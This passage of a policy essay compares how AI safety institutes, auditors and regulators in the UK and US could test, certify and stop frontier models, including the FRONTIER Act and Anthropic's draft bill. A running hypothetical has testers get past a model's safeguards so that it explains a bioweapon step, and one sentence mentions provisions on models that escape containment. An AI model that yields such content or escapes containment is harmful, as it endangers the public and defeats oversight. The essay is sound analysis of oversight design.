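The UK government instead gave its AI institute no statutory powers and a narrower focus on security. Thian reports in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that the institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse. Raconteur points out that the institute does not assess how a model will affect a particular industry or deployment.

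Ministers left that work to the existing regulators. In DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation?*, the technology and business secretaries wrote to 19 of them, including the regulators of medicines, finance, energy, aviation and water. Their letter says these regulators have an important role in helping organisations adopt AI safely, but it does not ensure that they share their findings with each other.

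The institute has done some work on AI in use. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for research on how society can withstand AI risks, and it later set out a plan for studying risks in real applications. This work carries out part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's idea, but as research rather than a regular service to regulators.

The argument for keeping the institute focused on severe risks is strong. If it divided its 100 or so technical staff among the 19 regulators, each would get five or six, and nobody would be left to test new models for their ability to hack or help make weapons. A regulator can hire a contractor to check a note-taking tool, but few contractors could take over those tests.

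The institute's staff would also be poor judges of many everyday faults. They would need a doctor to tell them whether a false statement about asbestos matters, and someone who knows lending to tell them whether a missing debt does. The MHRA's programme relied on clinicians, hospitals and companies for this kind of knowledge.

Sector regulators, however, are badly placed to investigate a model used across their sectors, since they may have no contact with its developer. The DRCF calls one version of this the "many hands problem", according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The model's developer, the supplier and the deployer all contribute to the result, so it is hard to say who is responsible for a failure.

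A small team at the institute could fill this gap without taking over the regulators' work. When a regulator suspected that a fault came from a shared model, the team would try to reproduce it on that model and a few others. The team would return the case to the regulator if the fault appeared only in the supplier's product, and otherwise write a short description that other regulators could use. To limit its workload, the team could take only cases that met, or nearly met, the four conditions for transfer.

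### Secrecy, trade secrets and incompatible records

An institute may be unable to share what it knows, even if it wants to. Participants in the workshop that Ziosi and colleagues summarised discussed coordinating with regulators and handling classified material, and the two can conflict. If the institute found a way to make a model attack a power station's control systems, the energy regulator would need to know, but the full method would help an attacker. The institute could tell most operators which systems to disconnect or update, and show the method only to a few people with security clearance.

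Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle for ordinary faults. A supplier that publishes its error rate may lose customers to a rival that has never measured its own. TORTUS AI agreed to publish under its own name, but a company with worse results might not have. Regulators can often demand this information, but confidentiality laws may limit what they can share with each other. Legislators could allow regulators to share technical descriptions of faults while protecting product designs and customers' data.

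Organisations can also delete records before anyone in another sector asks for them. TORTUS AI deletes the transcripts and notes it flags for review as soon as someone has reviewed them, and after 14 days at most. This protects patients, but a bank's investigators could not go back to the original cases months later. For its study, the company partly solved this problem by running real consultations through different combinations of safeguards in the background and keeping the scores but not the text. Another organisation can repeat a test like this on its own data if it has the instructions, the model version and a few invented examples.

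The records that survive may be hard to compare. A clinic might count notes with at least one false statement, a bank might count complaints, and a power company might count unplanned shutdowns. The choice of unit matters even within one set of results. TORTUS AI found the same fault in 39 per cent of notes but 2.9 per cent of passages. It also points out that there is no standard way to monitor tools like its own, so even two clinics might keep incompatible records.

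People in software security use a shared catalogue, called CVE, to number publicly known flaws, so that a hospital and a bank can tell whether they have the same one. AI faults are harder to catalogue because they may appear only some of the time and change with the wording of a request. An entry for an AI fault would therefore need a model version, a test and a failure rate. Regulators would also have to agree on who could correct an entry after a developer fixed the fault or a retest showed that the model had never caused it.

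## Whether one body should test, certify and regulate

Even when a public body finds a fault and knows whom to tell, the company responsible may deny that it matters. Suppose testers get round a model's safeguards three days before its planned release, and the model explains a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The developer replies that a determined reader could find the same step in published papers, and says it will release the model anyway.

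What happens that weekend depends on the testers' legal powers. Whether anyone should trust their judgement depends partly on what other jobs they have.

### Four designs and one disputed finding

The British institute is a research and testing body without regulatory powers. It would explain the finding to the developer, urge it to wait and warn ministers. It might also publish the finding if its access agreement allowed. If the developer still refused to wait, it would release the model on Monday.

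The best argument for this design is that it works quickly when companies cooperate. Engineers can show testers an unfinished model or an embarrassing log without calling a lawyer first, because the testers cannot punish anyone. Many disputes then end with the problem being fixed, as happened with the biological weaknesses that the institute found before one launch.

A tester with a legal right of access would be more like the NTSB, the American accident investigator, which can compel evidence but cannot give orders to an airline. It could demand the developer's own test results and check whether the published papers contain the missing step. It could publish an unwelcome finding without losing access to the company's next model, and it would have no release decision of its own to defend. But the model would still come out on Monday unless somebody else could stop it, and a company under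 compulsion may hand over only what the law names.

A full regulator could order the developer to wait. Its testers would work alongside its decision-makers, so less information would be lost between them, and everyone would know whom to blame for a bad decision. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, is the best example in favour of this design. It can recall a device, change its labelling or withdraw its authorisation.

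The FDA's record has limited relevance to frontier models because most of the AI devices it has authorised were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess. It had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, and Rost notes that none used generative AI. A full regulator of frontier AI would also need a legal definition of "too dangerous" and evidence that could survive an appeal, both of which would take time to develop.

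The fourth design is a supervisor of private auditors. In this case an audit firm would have found the problem, and the supervisor would read its report and the developer's reply. The supervisor could judge the dispute without a test of its own to defend, and it could send in a second firm to repeat the work. Private firms could also expand faster than a government department. However, a supervisor with no testers of its own would have trouble deciding which side was right about the published papers. It would also need the power to stop the release, or another body to refer the case to.

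Governments can combine these designs. For example, an audit supervisor could ask a separate government laboratory to settle technical disputes, and could refer dangerous cases to a minister.

### How a second job affects the first

A body that has certified a model has a reason to defend its certificate. If a new test reveals a danger the body missed, withdrawing the certificate means admitting the mistake, perhaps to people who relied on it. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. It let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, and after the second it grounded the aircraft later than many other countries did. There may be other explanations for the FAA's decisions, but a team that took no part in the original certification should review a disputed certificate.

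A tester who relies on a company's goodwill for access, and will need its next model in three months, may describe a serious weakness as a limitation or mention it only in a private letter, even if no one at the company asks for this. A legal right of access would remove much of the pressure.

The third conflict arises when the body that checks an industry must also promote it. Two American agencies had this problem, and the government eventually broke up both.

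### Nuclear power and offshore drilling

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In the early 1970s, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some researchers from the commission's own laboratories doubted the rules it had written for such an emergency.

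By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should develop nuclear energy and regulate its safety, according to the official history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That year Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. It gave development to a new energy agency and safety to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

In this split, Congress took the job of promoting the industry away from the regulator. It kept testing and regulation together by giving the NRC its own research office as well as the power to license and inspect plants, although people sometimes cite the split as a reason to separate the two.

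Many of the staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had come from the old Atomic Energy Commission, and changing the agency's legal duties did not immediately change how they worked. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, had a more direct financial conflict of interest. From 1982 it leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's royalties and enforced safety rules on the rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting a vast oil spill. A presidential commission concluded that, from the beginning, the service had had a financial incentive to promote drilling.

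The service was also short of staff and expertise. An Interior Department review counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Days before the explosion, the service took less than 90 minutes to approve BP's request to seal the well with an unusually deep cement plug.

In October 2011 the Interior Department finished dividing the service into separate offices for leasing, safety and revenue. This removed the conflict but did not supply the missing expertise. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that a reorganisation of the new safety bureau had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight.

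Both cases are good evidence against giving an AI safety institute the job of promoting AI. The American centre already has part of that job, since its first listed priority is to support AI adoption across the economy. But the cases don't show that a safety regulator should give up its own laboratory. A laboratory would help a regulator that barely understands what it is approving and takes 90 minutes to approve it.

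### One agency sets the threshold and applies it

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the technical knowledge and standing to catch a mistake.

Many regulators, including the NRC, both write rules and apply them. They can do so fairly because the rules are public, they explain their decisions, and companies can appeal. But the NSA's threshold is secret, and developers have little scope to challenge its decisions. The agency also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

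The Federation suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' fees. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model.

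This would help, mainly against influence from developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors these research centres, so an assessor might still hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. Adding a few assessors paid by another department would be a simple improvement.

### The American centre and the White House

The US centre's new informal reporting line to the White House is a separate worry. The Associated Press based its report on it, which ABC News carried in November 2026, on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. In August, members of Congress had already started asking why the centre no longer published its model assessments.

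Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on subjects such as biological weapons, or that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry. The AP's article gives no example of a changed finding, but this is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders are unlikely to notice softened findings if they cannot read the assessments.

Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a test result is of little use if no senior official reads it. The British experience also supports them, since a minister's private lobbying reportedly restored the British institute's access to new models after American companies stopped sharing them in September.

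The British institute now sits under the prime minister's office but has kept publishing, including an unflattering report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. So an institute's place in government matters less than whether its head can publish without permission. A law could require the American centre to publish a summary of every assessment within, say, 60 days, and allow it to withhold only details that would help an attacker. Officials could still ask the centre's head for advice every day.

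### Who could stop a release in the United States

The American government has already forced a model off the market without a law designed for the purpose. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, an Anthropic model, over a vulnerability whose seriousness was disputed. LawAI, a legal research group, says this in practice required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. It calls the result a de facto licensing regime and argues that Congress urgently needs to create a proper framework.

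Two proposals would do that in different ways. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic has circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico obtained and published it on 16 October.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Firms licensed by a new under secretary of commerce | Firms that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
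| Who sets standards for auditors | The under secretary | Nobody |
| Deadline for auditors to report an imminent danger | 72 hours after deciding that it exists | 72 hours after finishing the assessment |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Harm that justifies stopping it | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
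| State laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model on these grounds |

The dispute over the biological weapon would start with the auditor under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which requires the largest developers to give a licensed auditor access to records, staff and systems. If the auditor decided on Friday that the danger was imminent, it would have until Monday to tell the commerce secretary. It would have to report sooner than the law requires to leave time to stop the release.

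The secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could skip the usual notice to the developer if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order and would get a decision within another 30. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. With both orders, the government could keep the model off the market for about four and a half months before it needed a new finding.

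The developer's argument about published papers would matter a lot because the bill does not count information already public in a substantially similar form. The secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The developer could then go to court, and breaking an order could cost it up to $10 million a day per violation.

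Anthropic's draft reverses the order of events. After hearing from the evaluator, the department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge must consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Unless the judge granted a temporary order, the model could stay on sale during the case.

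A serious argument for going to a judge first is that a commerce secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company that had annoyed the president, and a few weeks off the market could badly damage the company even if it won in the end. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after what happened to Fable. The FRONTIER Act addresses this worry by requiring written reasons, expiry dates and notice to Congress within three days. It would also make emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the department could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

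The FRONTIER Act's approach is better in the weekend case. If the government is wrong, the developer loses some weeks of sales. If the developer is wrong, someone may already have learned the missing step by the time a judge rules, and withdrawing the model would not undo that.

### The bills' own conflicts of interest

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would do little about the evaluator's conflict of interest. It would let developers pay evaluators as long as the fee does not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In a post that Hashim quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to be cheap and undemanding, and the Gujarat experiment suggests he is right.

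The draft is also weaker than the company's public position. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments and industry should set standards for evaluators, but under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set them. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, where he thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

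The FRONTIER Act handles auditors better, though a developer would still choose its own from the licensed firms. At least every six months, the auditor would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it. The under secretary could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, which would provide a legal basis for repeat checks like those that worked in Gujarat.

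One provision of the bill could discourage auditors from reporting their own mistakes. The under secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate protection, unless the auditor shows that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to carry it out. An auditor that discovered its own mistake would have to report it within seven days, and could lose its business by doing so. This is a stronger form of the certifier's conflict. The bill should let an auditor keep its licence if it promptly admits an honest mistake.

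Auditors would also have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, because the bill defines adequate protection that way. An expert in biological weapons can say whether the missing step is dangerous, but has no special knowledge of how much good the model will do. The developer will make its own case for the benefits. It would be better for auditors to report on the danger and for an accountable official to weigh it against the benefits.

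The bill gives the final decision on emergency orders to the commerce secretary, who must consult the under secretary but need not follow the advice. The nuclear and offshore cases suggest that this is a problem, because the Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. A secretary whose main work is promoting American AI abroad may be slow to take an American model off the market. Congress could give the power to an independent agency instead, or at least make the under secretary's advice public.

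Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an earlier discussion draft that would have had the existing US centre license the auditors and receive accident reports. The July bill gives both jobs to the new under secretary. A separate bill, amended by the House Science Committee (2026), would put the centre into law under a different under secretary. If Congress passed both bills, researchers at the centre could help settle technical disputes without having licensed the auditors involved, although the centre and the licensing office would still answer to the same commerce secretary.

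### What Congress and Parliament have done

Neither American proposal is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

Other members of Congress would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. After the break-in at Hugging Face, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill to let the department shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Homeland Security has less reason than Commerce to protect the industry's sales, but it would still need somebody to tell it which systems are dangerous.

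Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Newsquawk, a financial news service, cited a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against them.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while laws that mostly copied existing company practice had passed. A bill giving government testers a right of access may therefore be more likely to pass than one creating a power to block releases, though the summer's break-ins may have changed what legislators will accept.

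Britain has discussed a law for longer but made less progress. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would not run directly. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced his own bill to create an AI authority, whose tasks would include accrediting independent auditors. Parliament has passed neither plan, and the institute has moved closer to ministers instead.

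Kyle's plan was a version of the second design. Binding agreements and some distance from ministers would let the institute publish its finding about the biological weapon without fear of losing access to the next model. Ministers would still need a separate power to stop the release on Monday.
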